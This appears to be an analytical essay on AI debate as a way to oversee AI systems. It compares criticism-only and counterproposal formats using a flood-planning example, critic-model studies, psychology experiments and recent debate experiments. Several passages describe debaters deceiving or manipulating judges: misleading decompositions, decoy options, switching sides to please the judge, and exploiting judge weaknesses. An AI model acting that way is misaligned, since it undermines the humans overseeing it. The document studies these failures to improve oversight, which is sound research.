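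In *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano has two systems, Alice and Bob, argue about whether Alice's proposal is roughly optimal. He assumes that Bob can find a convincing argument against any proposal that is significantly worse than optimal. He says this essentially follows from his assumption that Alice can find and defend a nearly optimal action. If Bob is as capable as Alice, he can find that action too and show that it is better than what she proposed. Without counterproposals, Christiano would need another reason to believe that Bob can always expose a mediocre plan. Even with counterproposals, he assumes that the debaters can find a nearly optimal action, which is the hardest part of choosing a flood plan.

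### Christiano's second learner

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure for a system that acts in ways its human operator would approve of. The procedure uses two learning systems, A and B, which play roughly the parts of Alice and Bob.

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system takes the action and moves on to the next decision.
2. In the other 1%, B reviews the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, the system takes the action and B receives 0.
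3. If B challenges the action, the system notifies the operator and asks her to score both A's proposal and B's challenge.
4. The operator may consult further AI systems that follow the same procedure, except that every one of their proposals goes to review.
5. The operator gives A a reward of 1 or −1, depending on whether the proposal seems good, and gives B 1 or −1, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
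6. The system takes no action yet. It returns to the first step and asks A for a new proposal.

Christiano calls the fourth step critical because the operator uses the extra systems to find and weigh possible faults she might not notice or understand alone. The 1% review rate suits a system that makes thousands of small decisions, but a town choosing one flood plan would want that decision reviewed.

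In these six steps, B can only challenge a proposal or stay silent. Christiano's Arbital post on comparisons describes a fuller version in which the critic can make a counterproposal, and the overseer adjusts the original action's rating based on how good the counterproposal is. The levee might get a good rating by itself but a poor one after the critic names the buyout. If the other steps stay the same, the system doesn't then carry out the buyout. It returns to A for another proposal, and A has reason to propose something better than the levee.

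The rewards discourage B from raising trivial or invented flaws. If B has a probability q of persuading the operator, a challenge is worth q − (1 − q) on average, and silence is worth 0, so B should challenge only when q is above one half. B should therefore also keep quiet about a real flaw if it has only a 40% chance of persuading the operator about it.

B would point out more of these flaws if the penalty were smaller. If the penalty for a failed challenge is c instead of 1, B should speak when q > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of ¼, B should speak when q is above 20%. With no penalty, B has nothing to lose by challenging everything. It makes sense to set the penalty lower when a village could be destroyed than when the only risk is that the signs turn out to be useless.

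The operator's scores should also reflect how bad a mistake would be. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an AI system deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Suppose the system expects the overseer to know whether the bridge is safe, and to give 1 to the best action and 0 to any other. It will then drive across, because crossing is very likely to be the best action. He suggests a very low rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for excessive caution.

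B may also be unreliable. *Handling errors with arguments* proposes giving B many chances to challenge the same action. Christiano pictures B as a mixture of many systems, of which perhaps only 5% behave sensibly. With 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one sensible system reviews the action is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reaching 95% takes about 60 tries. The repeated tries make reviewing much slower, and they help only if the sensible systems know what is wrong.

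### Three rules for the opponent

The town can forbid counterproposals, allow them or require them. In the table, a counterproposal is an actual project, so doing nothing doesn't count.

| Rule | What the judge must assess | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism only | Whether the plan is better than the default | Harmful plans and hidden defects, even if the critic has no plan | Better plans, and mediocre plans without a clear flaw |
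| Optional counterproposal | The plan against the default, and against a rival if the critic offers one | The same defects, and better plans that the critic can find and defend | Better plans that nobody finds, or that the critic doesn't need in order to win |
| Compulsory counterproposal | Which of two plans is better | Better plans that the critic can find and defend | Harmful plans when the critic's own plan is worse |

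The compulsory rule works badly when Bob understands the danger but has no good plan. To oppose demolishing the dam, he might have to invent a project in a hurry, and Alice could win by attacking it. If the rule let him defend doing nothing, he could stop the demolition, but the rule would then be almost the same as the optional one.

With an accurate judge, the optional rule gives Bob a reason to name a better plan when the town most needs one. He can defeat the demolition by criticism alone, but the levee is better than doing nothing, so to defeat it he has to name the pumps or the buyout. He loses this reason if the judge gives too much weight to flaws.

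Allowing counterproposals also adds a second search for plans. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 30% chance of thinking of the buyout. If only Alice may propose plans, the town has a 30% chance of hearing about it. If Bob may propose them too and searches independently, the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The gain is smaller if their searches overlap.

Forbidding counterproposals can make it harder to criticise well. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people on physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that dishonest debaters often broke a question down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only attack this argument seemed to do worse than one who also made a positive case, although this was an impression from early, informal debates and was not measured. The researchers therefore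 wanted both sides to present an argument and attack the other's. The same problem can arise in flood planning. If Alice asks how best to keep the river out of the town, Bob can spend the whole debate on the height of the levee. He can only raise the buyout, which would move the houses, if he is allowed to change the question.

Letting Bob offer a counterproposal takes more of the judge's time, because a rival plan needs as much scrutiny as the original. Without that scrutiny, Bob could win with an impressive plan whose flaws Alice has had no chance to expose. The extra time seems worthwhile when the town is choosing what to build. For a quick check that a proposal won't cause a disaster, criticism alone takes less time and may be enough.

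### What trained critics find

Research on training AI critics has mostly used criticism alone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to find faults in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Paid reviewers listed every fault they could find, without help or after seeing up to eight criticisms written by the model. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw.

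Reviewers who had the model's help found about 50% more faults overall. The people who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries checked whether the reviewers had found the hidden flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without the model's help | With the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Average number of valid criticisms | 0.62 | 0.96 |
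| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the ones people wrote alone, though more than a quarter of each kind were invalid. The people who wrote the summaries may have been reluctant to accept faults they hadn't planned, so the true share of invalid criticisms could be lower.

Most of the additional faults were minor, although reviewers also found more major and critical ones. For summaries written by the model, the help raised the share in which reviewers found any fault from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A town that sends one plan to a thorough critic and another to a careless one could easily prefer the second plan just because its critic found fewer faults.

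Most of the model's criticisms said that a summary had left something out, which the model could check against the original passage. When a summary described a medieval kingdom, for example, a critic could object that the story took place in a video game, because the passage mentioned Minecraft. A critic might not notice a missing flood plan as easily, because no document lists everything a town could do about its floods.

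Saunders and colleagues also found some evidence that models could recognise poor summaries without being able to say what was wrong with them. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but this gap did not clearly narrow. A critic in that position has the same difficulty as Bob with the signs, who can tell that the plan is mediocre but has no flaw to report.

Criticism can also improve an answer. In the study, revising a summary in response to the best of several criticisms worked about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best. The researchers found this mildly surprising, because a revision may have to start from a poor answer, and they guessed that combining the two methods would work best with enough computing power. The difference could be much larger for the town, because criticism of the levee would probably lead to a better levee, while a new attempt might lead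 to the buyout.

OpenAI later applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then ranked criticisms of the altered code. They also recorded whether each criticism was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. The separate questions were needed because a criticism that identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim may help a programmer more than one that correctly lists two quibbles.

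The critic attached its comments to quotations from the code. This helps a reader check a bug, but it would be awkward for objecting that the town should have considered the buyout, because the levee plan has no sentence to attach that comment to.

How developers reward a critic affects how many flaws it invents. The model that Saunders and colleagues trained had to criticise even a perfect summary, though separate scores could later filter out useless criticisms. Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob with his share of the judge's votes. If Alice's solution to a mathematics problem were correct and an invented error would win Bob a quarter of the votes, he would receive 0.25 for inventing it and nothing if he were honest and the judge gave Alice every vote. Under Christiano's rewards, a challenge with a one-in-four chance of success would earn Bob −0.5 on average, so he would do better to stay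 silent.

Even with this incentive, Bob made the judge much harder to fool. This is good evidence for the critique-only format when one error is enough to reject an answer, as in a mathematical proof. It is weaker evidence for plans, because a plan can be free of errors and still be much worse than an alternative.

Researchers could test whether critics notice missing alternatives by adapting the method of inserting bugs. They could take decisions in which experts had compared several plans and agreed on the best, give a critic only the second-best plan, and count how often it named the best one. To measure invented objections, they could give it the best plan and count how often it claimed to have a better one.

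## What experiments with people show about missing options and rival plans

Debaters sometimes withhold a good plan, which would matter less if judges could tell that one was missing. Psychologists have tested how well people notice missing options and how a rival option changes their opinion of the first.

### Whether people notice what a list leaves out

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They showed students diagrams of why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full diagram, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw diagrams with three main branches missing. Everyone read that the main branches probably didn't cover everything, then estimated how many of every 100 failures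 belonged to each branch they could see.

Students who saw the full diagram blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39 failures in 100, and put another 8 under "other". Students whose diagram left out those three branches should have put about 47 under "other" if they noticed the gap, but they put only 14. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also reports a repeat with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

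| Participants | Missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved only about 16%. Expertise may have helped, although only 29 mechanics took part, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In a second study, students who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

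Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). Such trust would be a particular danger in a debate, because a judge who hears two capable debaters compare the levee with the pumps may assume that one of them would have mentioned anything better.

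### Forgetting what else the money could buy

The opportunity cost of an option is the value of the best alternative the chooser gives up. If the town builds the levee when its best alternative was the buyout, the opportunity cost is the value of the buyout. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) tested in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* whether shoppers think about opportunity costs without a reminder. They asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. For half, the alternative was worded as "not buy", and for the rest, as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The two wordings mean the same thing, but 75% of the first group chose the DVD and only 55% of the second did.

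They found similar effects when people chose between a cheap product and an expensive one. This time the reminder was a note that buying the cheaper one would leave the buyer with some money.

| Choice | Chose the cheaper product, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Two iPods, among people who bought one | 37% | 73% |
| Two real mugs, paid for with real money | 40% | 60% |
| Two stereos | 66% | 87% |
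| Two stereos, after listing each one's advantages and disadvantages | 70% | 86% |

The last row is the most relevant to debate. Students who had to list advantages and disadvantages still responded to the reminder, and only 13% of those who didn't get the reminder mentioned anything else they could buy. A judge could likewise examine the levee thoroughly without asking what else the town could do with $10 million.

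Frederick and colleagues drew attention to the price difference between two stereos by describing the better one as costing "$300 more", but this did not make the cheaper one more popular. In another experiment, 47% of students who first listed things they would like to buy for about $20 chose the cheaper of two phones, compared with 30% of the other students. The council could try something similar by asking the judge to list other flood plans before the debate begins.

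Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, later combined 39 experiments, with 14,005 observations in total, and found a smaller effect. The average was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the original experiments, and it fell to 0.16 when they left those experiments out. The overall odds ratio was 1.48, which means that if 75% of people would buy the DVD without a reminder, about 67% would buy it with one, rather than 55%.

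The evidence on public spending is mixed. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked 957 people, including experts on health care priorities, to decide as policy makers whether to fund a health programme. A reminder that the money could go to other programmes made them six to ten percentage points less likely to fund it. Maguire and colleagues included two other policy studies, one of which found a large effect and the other none.

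Bob might win some debates by reminding the judge that $10 million would do a lot of good elsewhere, without proposing a better use for it. He could say the same about the $40 million for the buyout, even though no other plan is better. The judge should therefore treat the reminder as a reason to ask Bob for a specific plan, not as evidence that a better one exists.

### Judging plans together or separately

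When Bob does name a plan, he also changes how the judge sees Alice's. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller one offered more.

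Hsee attributes the reversal to how easy each feature is to judge without a comparison. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. In a second experiment, 112 students set salaries for two programmers. One had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in a particular language, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate rated grades much easier to judge than experience (3.7 versus 2.1 on a four-point scale). They offered more to the candidate with better grades, while students who saw both candidates tended to favour the more experienced one.

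The reversals were statistically clear in both experiments, though some of the preferences behind them were weak. For example, the preference for the intact dictionary among students who saw only one could easily have been due to chance. But Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with similar reversals.

Seeing both options can correct an obvious mistake. Hsee (1998) compared a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces with a larger set that had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favourably than people who saw only the larger set judged theirs. People who saw both preferred the larger set.

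A judge who hears only about the buyout can easily imagine how families will feel about leaving their homes, but may not know whether the buyout's flood risk is low until someone proposes the levee to compare it with. A sound plan may therefore look worse alone than beside a rival, which is a good argument for letting Bob make a counterproposal.

Choosing the rival plan also gives Bob some control over what the judge notices. If Alice proposes the pumps, Bob can draw attention to their 20% flood risk by proposing the buyout, or to their cost by proposing the levee. He might propose nearly identical but slightly quieter pumps, and the judge might then choose by noise, which nobody would have considered otherwise. To test whether the verdict depends on the pairing, one group of judges could compare the plans while another assesses each plan separately.

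### Adding an inferior option

A third option can change the choice between two others even if nobody wants it, which is known as the decoy effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) by adding a third product to a choice between two. The new product was worse than one of the originals in every respect, but at least as good as the other in some respect. More people then chose the product that clearly beat it, although many theories of choice assume that a new option cannot make an existing one more popular.

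In the flood example, suppose the judge can't decide between the levee, which costs $10 million and leaves a 10% flood risk, and the buyout, which costs $40 million and leaves a 2% risk. Bob supports the buyout, so he mentions a second version that costs $45 million and leaves a 3% risk. The original buyout is cheaper and safer than this version, while the levee is cheaper but riskier. The judge has learned nothing about the levee or the original buyout, but may now find the original buyout more attractive.

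Later researchers have questioned how common the effect is outside the laboratory. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described products with numbers, but generally not when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that only a small minority of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Debaters would probably describe flood plans by cost, time and risk, the kind of description that most often produces the effect.

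*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option to the usual pairs can also affect the reversals that Hsee found.

A debate with only two proposals gives Bob fewer chances to use a decoy, because he must use his one proposal for the plan he wants to win. He could still mention a bad plan in passing, so the rules might require the judge to ignore any plan that neither side is defending. If the format allows many proposals, separate judges could compare each pair without seeing the other proposals.

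### Whether a rival plan helps more than criticism

Management researchers have compared criticism with counterproposals. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan without offering another, much like the opponent in a critique-only debate. In dialectical inquiry, the second side also proposes a plan based on opposite assumptions. If the first side proposes the levee on the assumption that people will go on living by the river, the second side assumes that they will move and proposes the buyout. Reversing the assumptions gives the second side a systematic way to look for options that the first has missed.

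The management researcher Richard Cosier observed that the evidence for dialectical inquiry from several field studies was inconclusive, while other findings indicated that devil's advocacy might be better. He suggested that criticism might bring the same benefits without anyone having to specify an alternative.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and ordinary discussion in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups of business students each used one of these methods to analyse a company's situation and agree on a strategy to recommend. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations than ordinary discussion. Dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions, but its recommendations were not clearly better. Students in the ordinary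 discussions were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers. Both conflict methods again did better than ordinary discussion, and neither outperformed the other. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members produced alone. Groups that used either conflict method did better than their average member, while groups that talked until they agreed did not.

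Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than advice from a single unopposed expert, an arrangement close to consultancy. Dialectical inquiry showed no clear advantage over the expert. The studies therefore provide reasonable evidence that opposition helps, but little evidence that the opponent also needs to propose a rival plan.

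This is weaker evidence against counterproposals than it seems. In dialectical inquiry, the second side has to reverse the first side's assumptions, so if those were correct, the rival plan may be poor. But Bob can propose any plan, and he wins only if the judge prefers it. The experiments also rated the overall quality of the recommendations instead of counting how often each method found a known better option that had been hidden. That count matters most when the debaters might miss the buyout.

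An opponent who only plays the part may also be less useful than one who really disagrees. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups the members had initially favoured the same option, and in others they had disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. People tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. It is unclear what would count as real disagreement between two copies of one AI model, since neither may hold a view the way a manager does. But the finding gives some reason to let debaters choose which plans to defend.

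### Counterplans and permutations

Competitive debaters have dealt with unlimited alternatives for decades. In policy debate, which is common in American schools and universities, one team proposes a plan and the other opposes it. The opponents can defend present policy or offer a rival plan, called a counterplan. The judge considers only the policies that the teams raise, so the first team doesn't have to prove that its plan is better than every possible alternative.

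The counterplan has to compete with the plan, meaning that it gives the judge a reason to reject the plan. Otherwise, the opponents could win by naming any good idea, even one that has nothing to do with the plan. The counterplan competes if the town cannot do both, or if doing the counterplan alone is better than doing both. The first team can dispute that it competes by proposing a permutation, which combines the whole plan with all or part of the counterplan.

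Suppose Alice proposes the levee, which is worth 40, and Bob proposes paying upstream farmers to let their fields flood, which is worth 50. If the judge only compares the two, Bob wins. Alice replies that the town can do both, which is worth 60. Bob's plan isn't a reason to reject the levee, so Alice defeats the counterplan.

| Bob's counterplan | Counterplan alone | Levee and counterplan | Does it compete? |
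|---|---|---|---|
| Pay upstream farmers | 50 | 60 | No |
| Buy and clear the lowest houses | 80 | 70 | Yes |

Alice's permutation fails against the buyout. Once the lowest houses are gone, the levee has less to protect but still costs $10 million. It may also do harm. Slovic and colleagues note that levees give people a false sense of security and encourage building on land that floods. The buyout alone is worth 10 points more than the buyout and levee together, so Bob has shown that the town should reject the levee.

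Alice could also try a partial permutation, such as building the levee and buying only the ten most exposed houses. The buyout competes only if it is better than every such combination:

v(c) > v(p + c′) for every part c′ of c, including none and all of it.

Here p is the plan and c is the counterplan. Policy debaters generally do not let Alice drop part of her plan or add something that appears in neither proposal. The first restriction resembles the rule against changing answers in the holiday debate, because Alice has to keep defending everything she proposed.

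A successful permutation does not support the claim that a plan is the best action. When Alice shows that the levee and the payments to farmers are worth 60 together, she also shows that the levee alone, at 40, is not the best action. Policy debate asks whether the town should adopt the levee, possibly with other measures. If the question is what the town should do overall, each proposal should describe everything the town would do. Any two different proposals then compete, and Bob can propose the levee with the payments as a single plan.

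Bob can also copy most of Alice's plan and change one detail, for example by building the levee everywhere except beside the school. Policy debaters disagree about whether judges should allow such plans. They are useful if the levee would harm the school, but they can turn a debate about flood protection into a debate about one short stretch of wall. As before, requiring a margin of victory would discourage trivial changes.

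Tournament results show who won but not whether the winning policy was better, so they are no evidence that counterplans and permutations help judges choose well.

### Applying these results to judges of AI debaters

Nobody in the fault-tree or spending experiments gained anything by pointing out what was missing, so the experiments are most informative about debates in which neither side mentions the buyout. If Bob mentions it, the judge no longer has to notice that it is missing, and the question is whether the judge can assess the plan.

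Most participants also had little at stake. According to Maguire and colleagues, all the experiments on opportunity costs involved hypothetical choices, except for the one with real mugs. A judge who has days to decide, expert advice and responsibility for the result might do better. The mechanics' results give some reason to expect expertise to help, but the mechanics still put less than half as many failures under "other" as they should have, which is a reason not to rely on it.

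Another difference from AI debate is that the managers knew about as much as their critics and wrote the final recommendation together, so they could take a good idea from either side. A judge in a debate has to pick a winner, and may know far less about flood engineering than the AI systems do. A counterproposal could help the judge less than it helped the managers, because checking an unfamiliar plan takes knowledge the judge may not have.

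Trained debaters could also exploit these effects better than the experimenters did. The experimenters chose a few options and wordings in advance and measured the average response, while debaters could learn through training which rival, decoy or reminder works best on a particular judge. An effect that is small on average could then decide many close debates.

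## What AI debate experiments have tested

Researchers have run debates between AI systems since 2018, mostly on questions with a known right answer, so that they can check whether the judge picked it. Whether these experiments provide evidence about missing options depends on who supplied the options, whether the right one was always among them, and whether a debater could add another.

### Ten handwritten digits

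The first experiment, Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit game, came fairly close to testing the question. The options were the ten labels from 0 to 9. The judge, a small neural network, recognised a digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six.

When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels instead, the honest player won more often if the liar had to name its label in advance. The order of play also affected the results.

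| Pixels | Liar names a label in advance | Honest player wins, going first | Honest player wins, going second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |

The order of play mattered much less once the liar had committed to a label. With four pixels, the honest player gained 17 points by going second against an uncommitted liar, but only 3 against a committed one.

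Ten labels are still far from an unbounded set. For each picture, the researchers' program played a separate set of games for each of the nine wrong labels and counted the liar as the winner if it won with any of them. Testing every wrong answer this way would be impossible with 10²⁰ flood plans. The honest player also did not have to search for the right label, and neither player could name anything outside the list.

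A longer list of labels could also have given the liar more chances. If each of the nine wrong labels had the same independent chance of fooling the judge, that chance would have been about 1.3% with six pixels, because 0.987⁹ is about 0.889. With 99 wrong labels, the honest player would then have won about 27% of the time. But most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, so the judge's mistakes were not independent, and extra labels might have lowered the honest player's win rate by less than this.

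### A rival label and a trained judge

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a newer version of the game that also tests counterproposals. The researchers divided each picture into 36 cells and let the players reveal four. Alice named one of ten labels, and Bob followed one of three rules:

- He named no label and chose cells that would make the judge doubt Alice's.
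- He named a label immediately after Alice, which could be the same as hers.
- He named a label only after all four cells were visible.

The 2018 judge was trained on random pixels, so it did not account for players choosing which pixels to reveal. This time the researchers trained a separate judge for each format on actual games, so it could learn how the players selected evidence. The results below are for handwritten digits, with a judge that saw the revealed cells but not the labels the players named. In the two-turn games, each player revealed two cells at once, and in the four-turn games, they alternated.

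| Bob's rule | Alice's label right, two turns | Alice's label right, four turns | Judge's own guess right, two turns | Judge's own guess right, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism only | 92.6% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 85.2% |
| Names a label early | 93.8% | 88.6% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Names a label last | 88.1% | 84.6% | 87.8% | 81.4% |

Compared with criticism alone, naming a rival early made Alice's labels slightly more accurate, while naming one last made them less accurate. Consultancy did better than any of these, at 95.8%, with the same budget of trial judgements. Across their experiments with trained judges, the researchers found debate about as effective as consultancy, though they thought debate might do better on other tasks.

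The judge guesses poorly in the second row because the debaters can end up naming the same label. When Alice's label is strong enough to beat any rival, Bob does best by naming it too. The two then tie whatever the judge sees, so neither has a reason to reveal useful cells. Similarly, if two debaters both proposed the buyout, the town would still get it, but neither would gain by showing the judge why it was a good plan. Letting Bob name his label last avoids this problem, because he then ties only if Alice's label comes out ahead on the visible evidence.

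Bob was more useful when the judge had been trained only on random cells. As the consultant got better at choosing cells that would sway this judge, its labels became less accurate on all six sets of pictures, while the labels in debate stayed about as accurate. Even so, debate was never more than 2.9% better than a consultant who revealed random cells. Bob seems mainly to have stopped Alice from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

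### Two answers chosen by the researchers

When researchers moved from pictures to language, they usually reduced the possible answers to two. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. AI judges' accuracy was 48% without a debate and 76% with one, while human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. The experiment showed that debaters can bring out a fact the judge lacks, but the format did not let them propose a third answer.

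*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to questions about mathematics, programming, logic and images, again with two answers each. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but when they could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. The paper also tested open debate, in which one debater chose its answer and the opponent had to defend the other. Judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the chosen answer was right, but much better when it was wrong. This supports letting a debater choose its side when an opponent is present, but the debater was still choosing between two answers supplied by the researchers.

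In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a factual claim was true or false. No third answer was possible, so one side was always right.

The experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is more recent and much larger. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 defended both statements in each pair. About half of the human judges began with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate.

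| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is unlikely to be chance, but their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could have been chance, while the drop for the much smaller Gemma model was statistically significant. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so a good debate could add little. A judge choosing a flood plan would not know the answer in advance, so these AI results may be a poor guide there.

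Combining several people's votes after the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. With open proposals, though, majority voting could weaken Bob's reason to name the buyout.

The researchers acknowledge that their fixed statements test how well judges do on average, rather than against the most misleading claim a debater could find. The statements also do not test the best claim a debater could find.

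### Choosing between two actions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, came closer to testing decisions about what to do. They started with 300 subjective questions from existing collections, 200 of which were choices between two actions. They dropped every question where rewording changed a model's answer, leaving 145. Each question had two possible positions and no agreed right answer, so the experiment could measure who persuaded the judge but not whether the judge chose well.

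Before some debates, the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge was likely to prefer, but they rarely switched without the description. A debater choosing a flood plan might likewise propose the pumps because the judge already likes them, even if it would otherwise have recommended the buyout.

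The order of speaking also mattered. The second debater won far more than half the debates when it could read the first debater's argument before replying, in five of the six model pairings (all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash). It could not have won by naming a better option, because neither debater could add options.

This is a problem for the two-move test. If Alice opens with the buyout and Bob replies with the pumps, a judge who favours the last speaker may give Bob the win. Training would then push Alice away from the best opening. The town could still have them propose plans in turn, so that Bob has a plan to beat, but then have them argue simultaneously. Carro and colleagues also ran simultaneous debates, and showed the judge each debate with the arguments in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position.

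Even then, the judge usually chose the same side of a question no matter which models were arguing. Agreement across repeated debates averaged about 85%, which suggests that the judge's own view determined the outcome of many debates.

### Answers that the debater writes

In several experiments from 2026, one debater writes its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer could mark. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic could not offer its own solution, so if the proposer was wrong, the judge could reject the answer but had no correct one to choose instead.

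The judge's overall score is the average of its scores on right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. The last column shows how many points higher this score was with debate than with open consultancy.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
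| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single criticism.

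The judge can check an objection to a program by working through an input on which the program fails, but has no such simple test for the objection that the levee is a mediocre plan.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* looked at how debate affects the choice among many solutions. For each problem, the researchers had a model write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution, and 20 replies to each criticism. They then imitated training by drawing several solutions and keeping the one the judge scored highest. If a pool holds N solutions and the best has rank N, the best of n random draws is the solution with rank r with probability

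(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With ten draws from a pool of 50, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, even if the judge ranks the whole pool correctly.

On programming problems, picking the judge's favourite without criticism made the selected solutions less accurate, because the judge was easy to fool. Adding a critic corrected this. Choosing the strongest criticisms instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. The main results come from just 28 problems in programming, mathematical proof and logic. A further check was limited to problems the model had solved at least once in 50 attempts, so a correct solution was within its reach. The method can show whether debate helps a judge pick a correct solution from the pool, but not whether it helps a model think of one that the pool lacks.

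Actual training may need a stronger critic. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where Alice wrote the solution and Bob attacked it, Bob had to learn alongside her, since versions with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. Training may differ from choosing among ten solutions because it gives Alice much longer to learn how to get around a fixed critic.

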